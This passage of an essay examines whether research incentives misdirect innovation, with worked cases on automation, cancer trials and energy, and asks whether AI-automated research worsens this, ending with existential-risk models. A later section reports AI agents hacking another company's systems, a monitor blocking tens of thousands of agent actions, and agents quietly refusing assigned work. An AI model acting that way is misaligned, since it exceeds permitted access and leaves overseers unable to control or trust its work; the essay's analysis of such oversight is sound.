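The 0.15 is the share of pay that workers typically lose along with a job, and 0.63 is the share of people in work. The 0.39 is how far that share falls for each extra robot per 1,000 industrial workers, and 0.73 is the stock of robots. If the 0.39 is read as a fraction, doubling the number of robots would put 45% of workers out of a job. It is presumably in percentage points, in which case the harm is 0.07% instead of 7%, and the distortion almost disappears. Automation could still be excessive for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as inequality, but this estimate isn't evidence of that.

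The health estimate uses crude categories. Acemoglu had no detailed data sorting medical inventions into cures and prevention, so he measured how readily research responds to the burden of different diseases and applied that result to the choice between cures and prevention. The margins come from the accounts of listed companies, and the preventive group mixes vaccine makers with basic health providers. A separate calculation, based on the health gained per dollar from 71 technologies, gives a ratio of about 0.6, which is at least in the same direction.

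For energy, the result depends mostly on whether harm outside the United States counts. The 13% figure includes only damage to the United States, about $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Counting worldwide damage, about $185 per tonne, raises the harm to 94% of the value added. The best ratio is then close to zero, so there should be hardly any research on fossil-fuel engines.

### Crowding into hot fields

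*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) presents a model without either of these causes. Inventors receive the full social value of whatever they invent, but research still goes wrong because too many people work on "hot" problems, which are those with a high expected return for each researcher. A hot problem may be easy and of modest value, so a rush into hot fields can also lead to small improvements.

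The race described above is part of the explanation, and the rest is timing. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving either, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. With only one attempt, society gains 1.5 on average whether the two researchers split up or both work on the bigger problem. With a second attempt, splitting up at first is slightly better (about 2.55 compared with 2.5), because a valuable problem left unsolved can still be worked on later. But a researcher whose rival is already on the bigger problem can expect 1.25 by joining in and only 0.90 by working on the smaller one. Most of the benefit of leaving a good problem for later goes to other people, or nearly all of it when there are many competitors.

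Solving a problem also forces everybody else working on it to start on another, perhaps learning new methods or buying new equipment. Nobody takes this burden on others into account when joining a race. Researchers therefore keep crowding into the better problems until the extra value of those problems is lost, and a place on one is worth no more than a place on the worst problem anyone is tackling.

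Patents don't prevent this crowding, because they give inventors rights over solutions rather than over unsolved problems. In the model, the crowding would stop if somebody owned each problem and decided how many researchers to hire for it.

The losses could be very large. In a rough calculation based on estimates of patent values, competition achieves only about 28% of the best attainable value, and about 17% if moving between problems takes researchers very little effort. These figures deserve little weight. In a version of the model with a fixed set of problems, competition works perfectly if moving takes no effort, so it is odd that the estimated loss is greatest when moving takes almost none. The model also leaves out benefits of crowding, such as rival teams catching each other's mistakes.

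The loss in that calculation comes from the market putting too many people on each good problem as soon as it appears and then paying to move them. It doesn't come from a wrong mix of discoveries, because in the long run, when new problems arrive at a steady rate, the market solves each kind of problem as often as an ideal planner would. Research goes in the wrong direction mainly in the shorter run, while there is a stock of problems to choose from and the best ones get too much attention too soon.

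### The missing cancer trials

The best measurements of a distortion come from cancer research. When Budish, Roin and Williams wrote their paper, American regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs in five years, all for patients with the most advanced disease, while no drug had ever been approved to prevent lung cancer. One of the eight, Avastin, extended the typical patient's survival from 10.3 months to 12.3.

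A company usually has to show that its cancer drug helps patients live longer, so the rewards come much later for drugs that treat early cancer than for drugs that treat cancer that has spread. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate this. A company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread. The US National Cancer Institute paid for a trial of a treatment for early cancer, which took 18 years because most of the patients lived so long.

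To see whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. They found nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for cancers that had not, and only about 500 for cancer prevention. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, each 10-percentage-point increase in the five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

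This doesn't prove that companies neglect early cancer, because early cancers might be harder to treat or patients might want treatments for them less urgently. We can check these explanations against leukaemias and lymphomas, because regulators let companies judge drugs for these blood cancers by measuring blood cells and bone marrow, long before anyone knows who survives. If science or demand explained the shortage of trials, blood cancers with high survival rates should have few trials too, but they don't. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, the deadliest ones should also have had more trials than other equally deadly cancers, but they had about the same number.

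But society should also prefer quicker trials, so Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded ones. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Essentially all of the trials known to have lasted more than 20 years, the length of a patent, had public funding. The registry didn't list a funder for about half of its trials, though this would bias the comparison only if the missing data were related to survival.

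The history of drugs to prevent cancer is consistent with this. All six that regulators had approved either relied on an early sign of success or had publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, only had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

Budish and colleagues then estimated how much longer patients would have lived if trials for other cancers had been as quick as those for blood cancers:

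1. Survival of blood cancers improved more between 1973 and 2003. If other cancers had kept up, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average.
2. Going from a survival rate of zero to 100% adds about 8.1 years of life, so 13.2 points adds about 1.07 years per patient.
3. Over all Americans diagnosed with these other cancers in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years of life.
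4. At $100,000 a year, those years are worth $89 billion.

They call the estimate "rough at best", and the 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The 890,000 years is an estimate of what quicker trials would have gained, though people often take it as the cost of badly designed incentives. Some of that gain would come from society's own preference for quick projects, which isn't a distortion. The study also doesn't separate the effect of patents from that of impatient companies. In slides for a 2019 talk, *What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019), Heidi Williams notes that the estimates don't provide direct evidence about patents.

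*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* objects that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that patients with three of these four often survive for years. But these cancers are also very common, so companies could favour them for the size of the market. The pattern that Budish and colleagues found remained when they adjusted for the number of patients and when they compared stages of the same cancer.

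Quicker tests may not always lead to better treatment. According to *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking*, from the University of California, San Francisco, two-thirds of the cancer drugs approved from 1992 to 2019 relied on indirect signs of success, and only a third of those have since been shown to help patients live longer or better. The rest are unproven, though not necessarily useless. The extra trials do seem to have saved lives in blood cancers, but they might not for cancers with less reliable early signs.

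### The case for leaving direction to markets

The strongest argument against steering research is that nobody knows in advance what will work. Companies know their customers, costs and laboratories in far more detail than an official can. Competing companies test different guesses with their own money and can drop the ones that fail, whereas an official who has publicly backed a technology may find it hard to abandon. Acemoglu cites the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues that innovation advances step by step and that governments hamper it when they try to influence its direction.

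The record of governments gives this view some support. Acemoglu cites research finding that recent Chinese industrial subsidies did not make firms more productive, and that top-down incentives in Chinese universities distorted what academics studied. Traditional US Defense Department research contracts have become less effective over time, while more open-ended ones have produced more successful inventions. Some government policies have succeeded, such as South Korea's support for heavy and chemical industries, but those policies backed broad sectors. Interest groups may also capture a programme meant to correct the market. Public budgets for energy and environmental research fell by 8% while climate change remained unsolved, so governments don't reliably fill the gaps that markets leave.

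Acemoglu accepts much of this. He assumes that markets are better than governments at trying out new methods, and he estimates only distortions that officials could measure without predicting which technology will succeed. This excludes some plausible distortions. For example, he suspects that AI researchers put too much effort into matching human abilities because their colleagues admire such work, but an official would find it hard to tell a fad from a promising field.

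Superior knowledge is also a weak defence of markets when the law creates the bias. Governments decided how long patents last and what evidence a new drug needs. Williams told Drug Discovery News that the cancer findings don't mean "that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face. Companies may know a lot about which drugs will work, but drugs that take longer to develop are still less profitable because their patents run during development.

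Any claim that research is distorted also needs a defensible benchmark, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about which benchmark to use. Seed companies, for example, breed crops to resist the pests of rich countries. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry estimate that better targeting of conditions in poorer countries could raise world farm output by about 58%. The companies may be choosing correctly if the benchmark is what customers can pay, but the distortion is very large if a poor farmer's harvest matters as much as a rich farmer's.

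### Which distortions survive

The strongest evidence is for the bias against slow research. It comes from a comparison of real trials, and the evidence from blood cancers and public funding rules out the most obvious explanations other than bias. The size of the bias is unknown, because the figure of 890,000 years of life covers more than this bias alone.

The bias towards polluting technology also remains wherever the people who use it don't pay for the damage. To correct this bias, a government needs to estimate the damage, but it doesn't have to guess which clean technology will succeed. The size of the estimate depends on whether it includes harm to people in other countries, which is a moral question as much as an economic one.

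Unequal profit margins probably push medical research towards cures and away from prevention. Nobody has measured this well, and a high margin alone doesn't show that a particular drug gets too much research. The estimate for automation can't be used as it stands, because the harm figure it relies on appears to be about 100 times too large.

Crowding into hot fields is the hardest distortion to judge. The argument that it happens is sound, and it doesn't depend on companies underpaying for harm or overcharging for drugs. But to correct it, a funder would have to know what each unsolved problem is worth and how many researchers should work on it, and defenders of markets say planners lack that kind of knowledge.

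## Whether automated research worsens misaligned incentives

Several of these biases existed long before AI could do research, and some writers expect automation to make them worse. They argue that the people who direct research choose the projects that reward them most, which often aren't the ones that would do the most good. In their view, AI lets the same people direct far more research without changing their incentives, so the harm grows as research speeds up.

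### The argument in print

*Development in Progress* (2024), a long essay from The Consilience Project, makes this argument most fully. It covers technology in general, with AI as its latest example. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about global risks, co-founded the project to improve public debate.

The Consilience Project's *Part I* opens with the case of leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, stopped engines from knocking by adding a lead compound to their fuel. But the lead went into the air, and lead is especially harmful to children's brains. The last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021. By one estimate, lead poisoning still caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019.

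The Consilience Project blames competition for such cases. A company that spends money on avoiding harm to others has less left to compete with, so "those spending limited resources on internalizing costs are outcompeted by those who do not". Laws are supposed to correct this, but companies lobby to shape them. More powerful technology has larger side effects, which can now spread around the world before anyone understands them. Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, don't explain how to keep new solutions from causing worse problems.

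Schmachtenberger applied the argument to AI in a conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens. According to Conversational Leadership, he discussed how AI adds to existing risks and speeds up the wider crisis, and he contrasted intelligence with wisdom. *Development in Progress* similarly contrasts knowledge, which helps people reach their goals, with wisdom, which helps them choose good ones. Automated research mainly supplies knowledge. *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress*, another episode of Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, traces the problem to institutions whose values reinforce a need for endless growth.

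The Consilience Project isn't opposed to technology itself. It praises anaesthetics and the end of smallpox, and expects any lasting civilisation to need advanced technology, partly because groups that give it up lose to groups that don't.

The claim that harm is the norm in technological development is the weak point in the argument. The evidence is mostly a list of notorious products, such as asbestos, DDT and thalidomide, which can't show how common such disasters are. The longest case study, of artificial fertiliser, has the same problem. It lists dozens of side effects, from dead zones in the sea to lost crop varieties, and acknowledges that fertiliser largely freed people from famine, but it never weighs the harms against that benefit. It even treats a larger population's use of resources as a harm, without counting those people's lives as a benefit.

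Even if the essay is right about past technology, its conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to automated research. If AI multiplied everything by ten, the benefits and harms would both grow tenfold. Cheaper research also changes which projects are worth doing, even when everyone's rewards stay the same.

### A treatment and a fuel additive

Suppose a treatment for a tropical disease costs $1 billion to develop. It would be worth $2 billion to patients, but the health services that would buy it can pay only $300 million, so no company develops it. If automation cuts the cost to $200 million, a company can make a profit of $100 million, and patients get the treatment. Research has then moved closer to what people need, even though the reward for developing the treatment is still $300 million.

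Suppose a fuel additive also costs $1 billion to develop and would also bring in $300 million. It would be worth $400 million to motorists but would do $900 million of damage to other people's health. Nobody would develop it at that cost, but if automation cut the cost to $200 million, somebody would, and society would lose $700 million, counting the cost of the research.

Adding up the value to everyone gives this result:

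| | Each product costs $1 billion to develop | Each product costs $200 million to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice (treatment only) | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| What companies do | $0 (neither product) | $1.1 billion (both products) |
| Distortion | $1 billion | $700 million |

Cheaper research has reduced the distortion here, although it has also put a harmful product on the market. With other numbers, it would increase the distortion. If the additive did $1.5 billion of damage, the gap between the best choice and what companies do would be $1.3 billion, which is larger than before automation, but society would still be $500 million better off than when research was expensive. Automation can therefore make research more distorted and still leave people better off. In this example, cheaper research does more harm than good only if the additive does over $2 billion of damage.

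With these invented numbers, the cost cut changes the decision only for products whose sales would fall between $200 million and $1 billion. The effect on distortion depends on whether such products are mostly neglected treatments or mostly products like the additive, and nobody seems to have surveyed them.

If research became almost free, companies would develop anything that sells, including products for small markets and harmful products. They would still neglect research whose results nobody can sell, such as a trial of an exercise routine. The expense of research now keeps out some bad products along with many good ones. Without it, society would depend more on rules that block the bad products and allow the good ones. For example, if the maker of the additive had to pay for the $900 million of damage, the product would lose money however cheap the research became.

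The example also overstates how much automation would help develop the treatment. AI has done little so far to shorten clinical trials, while a company might develop an additive with simulations and a test engine. Suppose automation cuts the cost of developing the additive to $200 million but the cost of developing the treatment only to $600 million. Companies then develop the additive and not the treatment, and society ends up $700 million worse off than before. This seems a more realistic worry than AI multiplying good and bad research equally. Products that need careful testing on people, because they can do harm, will benefit from automation later than products that don't need such testing.

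### Who can afford the computing power

Cheap research helps the tropical patients only if the developer of their treatment can buy it at the low price. Automated research runs on chips, which are scarce. If other customers bid up the price of chips until the treatment costs $350 million to develop, nobody will develop it, while a product with $900 million in sales will still go ahead.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the total for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta was probably under half. But rising revenue and investment let the leading companies add computing power faster than the world as a whole, so they may hold a much larger share within a few years.

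A company that outbids others for scarce chips can be doing valuable research, such as developing a good cancer drug that will sell for a high price. Scarcity mainly hurts projects whose beneficiaries are poor or whose results nobody can sell. Cheap research would otherwise help these projects most, so scarce chips could cancel much of the benefit in the worked example while leaving the harm. The number of chips matters less if AI models keep getting cheaper to run, as they have for years, because a university could then do useful work with the chips it has.

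### Goals that a computer can score

Automation makes some kinds of research easier than others, even when the rewards are equal. AI is most reliable on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and METR warned that the doubling it found at Anthropic might hold only for such tasks. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR contrasted these tasks with "messy" ones that are harder to define.

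Social media shows how automation could distort research. According to The Consilience Project, platforms test designs on their users and keep the ones that hold attention. Attention is easy to measure, and the results come in within hours. To find out whether a design is good for teenagers, a researcher has to follow them for years and defend a definition of "good". Suppose AI cuts the cost of an attention test from $1,000 to $10 and the cost of a study of teenagers from $1 million to $800,000. A manager who cares about both goals could then run 100 times as many attention tests for the same money, but only a quarter more studies of teenagers. The platform could become more addictive even if everyone there cared about teenagers as much as before.

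Research on AI safety has the same divide. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety problem with a measurable target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. The comparison favors the agents, because two people working an ordinary week put in only about 80 hours. Still, $18,000 is very little for a research result, and this result helps safety.

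Automation favours research that can be scored, whether it is dangerous research or safety research. Much of alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values, has no agreed score. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up if AI began to improve itself rapidly. OpenAI admitted in September that it doesn't yet know how to complete that self-improvement process safely.

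### Races between companies

The Consilience Project's best example of a race is again social media. When TikTok's short videos drew users away in 2017, Instagram and YouTube felt they had to offer short videos too. Each company made a reasonable decision, but according to the essay, users ended up with shorter attention spans.

Automation could make such races harder to leave. If a company's research doubles in speed, a two-week pause gives up as much progress as a four-week pause did before. But if safety work also doubles in speed, the company can pause for half as long and lose no more progress than before. The pressure to skip safety work therefore grows only if safety work speeds up less than other research, which is likely if it has fewer measurable targets.

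Companies do sometimes accept delays to take precautions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused one form of training on models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up.

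Anthropic's record is mixed. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described its responsible scaling policy as a commitment to stop building systems that it could not control. The company has since loosened the policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of the policy drops the commitment to slow or stop even if others do not. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

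Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost the company money. It had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biology requests aggressively and refused to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases. The change to the scaling policy still seems the most important item on either list, because Anthropic dropped a promise to stop even if rivals carry on, and competition makes that kind of promise the hardest to keep.

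People often cite a race with China as an argument against slowing down at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety measures would affect that race too little to matter. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which amounted to a lead of one or two years, and China planned to compete mainly by applying AI faster in areas such as manufacturing and weapons. This is a good reply to politicians, but it doesn't help much with rivalry between American companies, whose leads are usually a matter of months, so even a short delay can change which one is ahead.

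### Researchers who can refuse

Employees are a check on a company's incentives because they care about more than money. Some refuse work they think is harmful, some want extra pay to do it, and some leave and explain why in public.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure added to public anxiety about AI. Within days, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both called for slower development. Coxon's resignation may have had little to do with those calls, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training, but no AI agent has drawn news coverage by resigning.

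Automation could weaken this check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while people oversee the work. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, when about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main platform. A company loses less when a researcher leaves if agents can take over the work, and it doesn't have to pay agents extra for work that people find distasteful.

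For now, the remaining researchers may have more power than before, because someone who directs a hundred agents is harder to replace than someone who writes code alone. OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its research. Employees also have their own biases, such as a desire for prestige and promotion, which agents don't need. Replacing employees with agents would remove some of that distortion, but it would also weaken a check on the employer's incentives.

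### How AI companies divide their effort

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how they divide their research between capability and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, includes the division of computing power as one of three measures for the public to follow. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research done by AI, the share was 12%, according to The Indian Express's *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

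If automation were pulling research away from safety, safety's share of the research done by AI should be lower than its share of all research. Instead it is twice as high, at 12% compared with 6%. If AI carried out a quarter of all research, measured by computing power, for example, safety would have made up 12% of that quarter and only 4% of the rest.

Part of the difference has a less flattering explanation. Anthropic points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. When agents take over that work, they use computing power for thinking that people used to do, so safety's share of computing power can rise even if its share of the total effort doesn't. The figures also cover only one week.

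Anthropic's count probably understates safety work in one respect, because it treats work as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally. The boundary is hard to draw, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, don't think anyone can sort research perfectly by whether it ends up making AI more capable. They would rather count too much as capability work than too little, since a company under pressure could relabel its projects.

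OpenAI reports that the number of workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and existing staff who moved over. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI responded to an incident in which its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

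A rise of 77% could still leave safety with a small share. If safety research began at 5% of all research time and nothing else grew, it would have reached about 8.5%. The figure also leaves out agents. When researchers move from capability work to safety, agents may take over their old work, so capability research might not slow down.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident suggests that ordinary incentives work when the victim is a known company and the damage is sudden and easy to trace to the developer's models. Lead from petrol, by contrast, harmed millions of strangers over decades, and nobody could trace a particular child's injury to a particular tank of fuel. Companies that automate their research will have a reason to deal with sudden, traceable harms, but they may not even look for slow harms that are hard to trace.

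Neither company's figures show that its research is distorted, because nobody has established what share of research should go to safety. If safety's share of AI-run research fell year after year while AI took over more of the work, that would be good evidence for the incentive argument. But the available figures cover only one week at Anthropic and nine months at OpenAI, and they are in different units.

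### What governments want from automated science

Governments are also deciding what automated research is for. Mint reports that China stepped up its programme after President Donald Trump announced the Genesis Mission in late 2025. Both programmes link data, AI models and computing power so that AI can propose hypotheses and robots can test them. Governments have an advantage over private companies here because national laboratories often hold the largest datasets.

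In its five-year plan of March 2026, China calls for faster use of AI in science as part of a push to lead in industrial AI. Officials hope automated laboratories will reduce the country's dependence on Western technology. In April the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne, an "AI scientist" that hundreds of universities and laboratories can use.

What the laboratories work on depends a good deal on who funds them. American ones received about $1 billion of venture capital in 2025, mostly for start-ups whose bold plans, such as finding a room-temperature superconductor, help them raise money. Chinese firms prefer research that soon makes a profit. XtalPi, whose robots in Shenzhen look for new drugs around the clock, serves 17 of the world's 20 largest pharmaceutical companies. It is also building a laboratory with the solar manufacturer JinkoSolar to test 1,000 solar cells a day,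 whereas a human researcher might produce one or two prototypes.

Similar machines do different work in the two countries, which supports the claim that people direct research towards what rewards them, but not the claim that those rewards lead to harm. Rewards can differ from the common good and still lead to research that largely serves it. Better solar cells reduce pollution, and cancer drugs help patients everywhere, even if the investors cared only about profit and the officials only about beating a rival.

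Surveillance is a harder case. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies in *AI-tocracy*. Local governments bought more of the software after protests, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products for both the state and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. So the government's wish to control protest made the industry more inventive, which was good for the industry and its customers but bad for people who wanted to protest.

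Human programmers wrote that software, so the study shows how government demand steers research but not whether automation strengthens that effect. Automation probably would in this case, because surveillance software is cheaper to develop and easier to fund than the tropical treatment. The software needs no clinical trials, a computer can score how well it recognises faces, and governments can outbid most other customers.

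### When the AI has aims of its own

So far the AI has done what its owners asked. When an AI makes an app more addictive because the company wants it to, the problem is human incentives, and making the AI more obedient would only make that problem worse. An AI that hacks another company when nobody asked it to is a different problem, which could arise even if its owners cared only about the public good. Taxes and liability laws might fix the owners' incentives, but they wouldn't reliably stop an AI from doing harm that nobody asked for.

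Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how often agents attempt something they shouldn't. In August 2026 its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000, before the agent could act. A second system checked transcripts afterwards, and staff reviewed about 50 serious cases a week. Many of the blocked actions may have been mistakes rather than attempts to pursue some other aim, and the total excludes any the monitor missed.

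In another case, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task that Anthropic had given them. According to Benzinga, nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The delay matters more here than the agents' reasons, because a company that doesn't know which parts of its research its agents have dropped doesn't fully control the direction of that research.

The two problems can also make each other worse. A company in a race has a reason to spend less on monitoring, which makes it easier for agents to depart from their instructions. Agents that openly refuse harmful work, as a conscientious employee might, could do some good. But they would be a weaker check than employees, because the company that profits from the work also trains the agents and so strongly influences what they refuse.

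## Whether faster progress is better, and why order matters

Even if AI companies had ideal incentives and their agents did exactly as they were told, people would still have to decide how fast research should go and which inventions should come first. The first argument for speed is that it would help people who are ill or poor now. If a disease kills 500,000 people a year, a cure that arrives five years sooner saves 2.5 million lives. If incomes in a poor country grow by 2% a year, they take 35 years to double, but at 4% they take 18. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes mainly about the dangers of new technology, but he accepts that incomes, living standards and life expectancy have risen over the past two centuries.

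These gains go mostly to people who live before the cure or the growth would have arrived at the slower pace. Someone born a century later has the cure either way. Over the long run, the value of speed also depends on how it affects the rest of the future, including how long humanity lasts.

### If humanity's end comes forward too

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Toby Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts everything permanently a year ahead, including science, the economy, culture and moral norms. He compares futures by plotting humanity's quality of life over time and measuring the area under the curve, a method he sets out more fully in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

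Suppose humanity has only five years left, in which quality of life would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Moving everything forward by a year can do one of two things:

- If the end date is fixed, the five years are now worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. Humanity has swapped a year at 1 for a year at 6.
- If the end comes a year sooner as well, only four years remain, worth 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total is 14, because humanity has skipped the year at 1 and got nothing in return.

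The first result is a gain only while quality of life is rising. If it had levelled off, the swap would be worth nothing. The second result is a loss however steeply quality of life rises, because people lose the first year and otherwise live through the same years as before.

Faster progress wouldn't change when an asteroid arrives, but it would bring forward a war fought with some future weapon or the exhaustion of a vital resource. Ord objects that historians have shown in detail how progress improved people's lives, but they can't tell from that evidence whether it is also bringing humanity's end closer. He doesn't judge which kind of ending is more likely or conclude that progress is bad.

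We can favour speed even if we are unsure whether humanity's end date is fixed. In the example, speeding up gains 5 if the date is fixed and loses 1 if it is movable, so it is worth it on average if the chance of a movable end is below five in six. If the extra year were worth only 1.2, the gain would be 0.2 and that chance would have to be below one in six. People who think life could become much better therefore have more reason to favour speed than people who don't, even if both groups hold the same view of how humanity will end.

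This calculation leaves out the possibility that speed changes whether a catastrophe happens. Progress could protect people from natural disasters, but Ord points out that there is little natural risk to remove. By one estimate, the chance that natural causes will drive humanity extinct is below one in 870,000 a year. Most of the risk probably comes from technology, and faster progress can either raise or lower it.

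### Risk per year and risk per invention

Some dangers build up with time. While countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, every year brings some chance of an accident or a war. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a dangerous period of 100 years is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If technology advances ten times as fast and the dangerous period lasts only ten years, the chance is about 1%, so faster progress helps a great deal in this case.

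Other dangers come from taking a single step. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. Had the risk been real, the world would have run it once, whether the test came in 1945 or 1965. Similarly, a hundred inventions that each carry a one-off risk of 0.1% carry a total risk of 9.5%, whether they arrive over a century or a decade. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls these dangers step risks and the first kind state risks.

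Speed does harm when inventions stay dangerous until people have built safeguards, and the safeguards can't be hurried. Suppose there are ten dangerous inventions. Each adds a risk of 0.1% a year until its own safeguard is ready, and each safeguard takes ten years to build. The total risk then depends on how the work on safeguards keeps up:

| Dangerous inventions | Safeguards | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
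| One every ten years | Ten years each | 9.5% |
| One a year | Ten years each, built one at a time | 40% |
| One a year | Ten years each, built side by side | 9.5% |
| One a year | One year each | 1% |

In the second row, the last invention arrives after nine years but its safeguard isn't ready until year 100, so it is dangerous for 91 years. The same tenfold acceleration can therefore quadruple the risk, leave it unchanged or cut it to about a tenth. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't judge faster invention without knowing how quickly safeguards are developed.

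### Growing rich enough to buy safety

Some people answer Ord by arguing that growth itself makes the world safer. The reply in the forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

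They start with a model in which each level of technology carries its own annual risk of catastrophe and the world has to pass through every level. Faster progress means less time at each level. If the annual risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, and speed can't make it more likely. If the risk does fall towards zero, faster progress brings safety sooner. Standing still is the worst choice in this model because the annual risk then lasts forever. A world that stopped at a level with a 0.1% annual risk would have an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years.

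In 2019 a commenter on an early draft of *Existential risk and economic growth* objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the risk would surely drop to nearly nothing, since nobody would be inventing new weapons. This is correct for step risks, which come from new inventions, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner now agree that complete stagnation is the safest path if those are the only risks. The objection doesn't hold for the risk from weapons that already exist.

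The first model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safer. The second does, and the reason is wealth. A planner decides how much consumption society should give up for the sake of safety. The decision depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the value of 1.5 that they use in their main simulation, a person's well-being is

2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √C)

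where C is consumption, as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. Well-being is 1 when C is 4, 1.5 when C is 16 and 1.75 when C is 64, and it never reaches 2. A rich society therefore gains little from yet more consumption but would lose a great deal in a catastrophe, so it pays for more safety. The annual risk rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich enough. Economists have found a similar pattern in models of pollution, and call the curve a Kuznets curve.

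In the simulation, the annual risk today is 0.1% and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a world that developed ten times as fast from now on would face at most a tenth of the total risk and have at least a 96% chance of surviving. If the model is right, automated research could greatly improve humanity's chance of survival.

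### What the result depends on

The wealth effect has to be strong. If γ is 1 or less, people still value extra consumption so much that the annual risk falls too slowly, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies that put γ above 1. They also assume that society can always lower the risk by spending all its new wealth on protection. Studies of consumers can't confirm this, because it is an assumption about technology.

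The planner also responds perfectly and at once. *Existential Risk and Growth* includes an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule instead. The annual risk starts at 0.1% and equals the level of technology multiplied by a safeguard factor that shrinks as 1 ÷ (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk for all time is only 0.2%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain eventually, even though the annual risk falls every year. The risk over the first century is still only about 1.8%, but that is about ten times the risk on the slower path over the same period.

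Rivalry between countries is a more serious problem for the argument than slow paperwork. A commenter in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* thread argues that a country that fears being conquered will spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is. The nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, when they were far richer than in 1945. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also lists lack of coordination among the things that could keep the risk from falling. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) judges that the models' main prediction, that societies put safety further ahead of growth as they get richer, seems consistent with the data. Both could be true, because a country can make its factories safer on its own but will hesitate to give up a weapon that its rival keeps.

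For step risks, the effect of speed depends on whether it is more dangerous to run experiments together than one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, ζ (zeta), for this. If safety policy stays the same, developing m times as fast multiplies the total step risk by

m^(ζ − 1)

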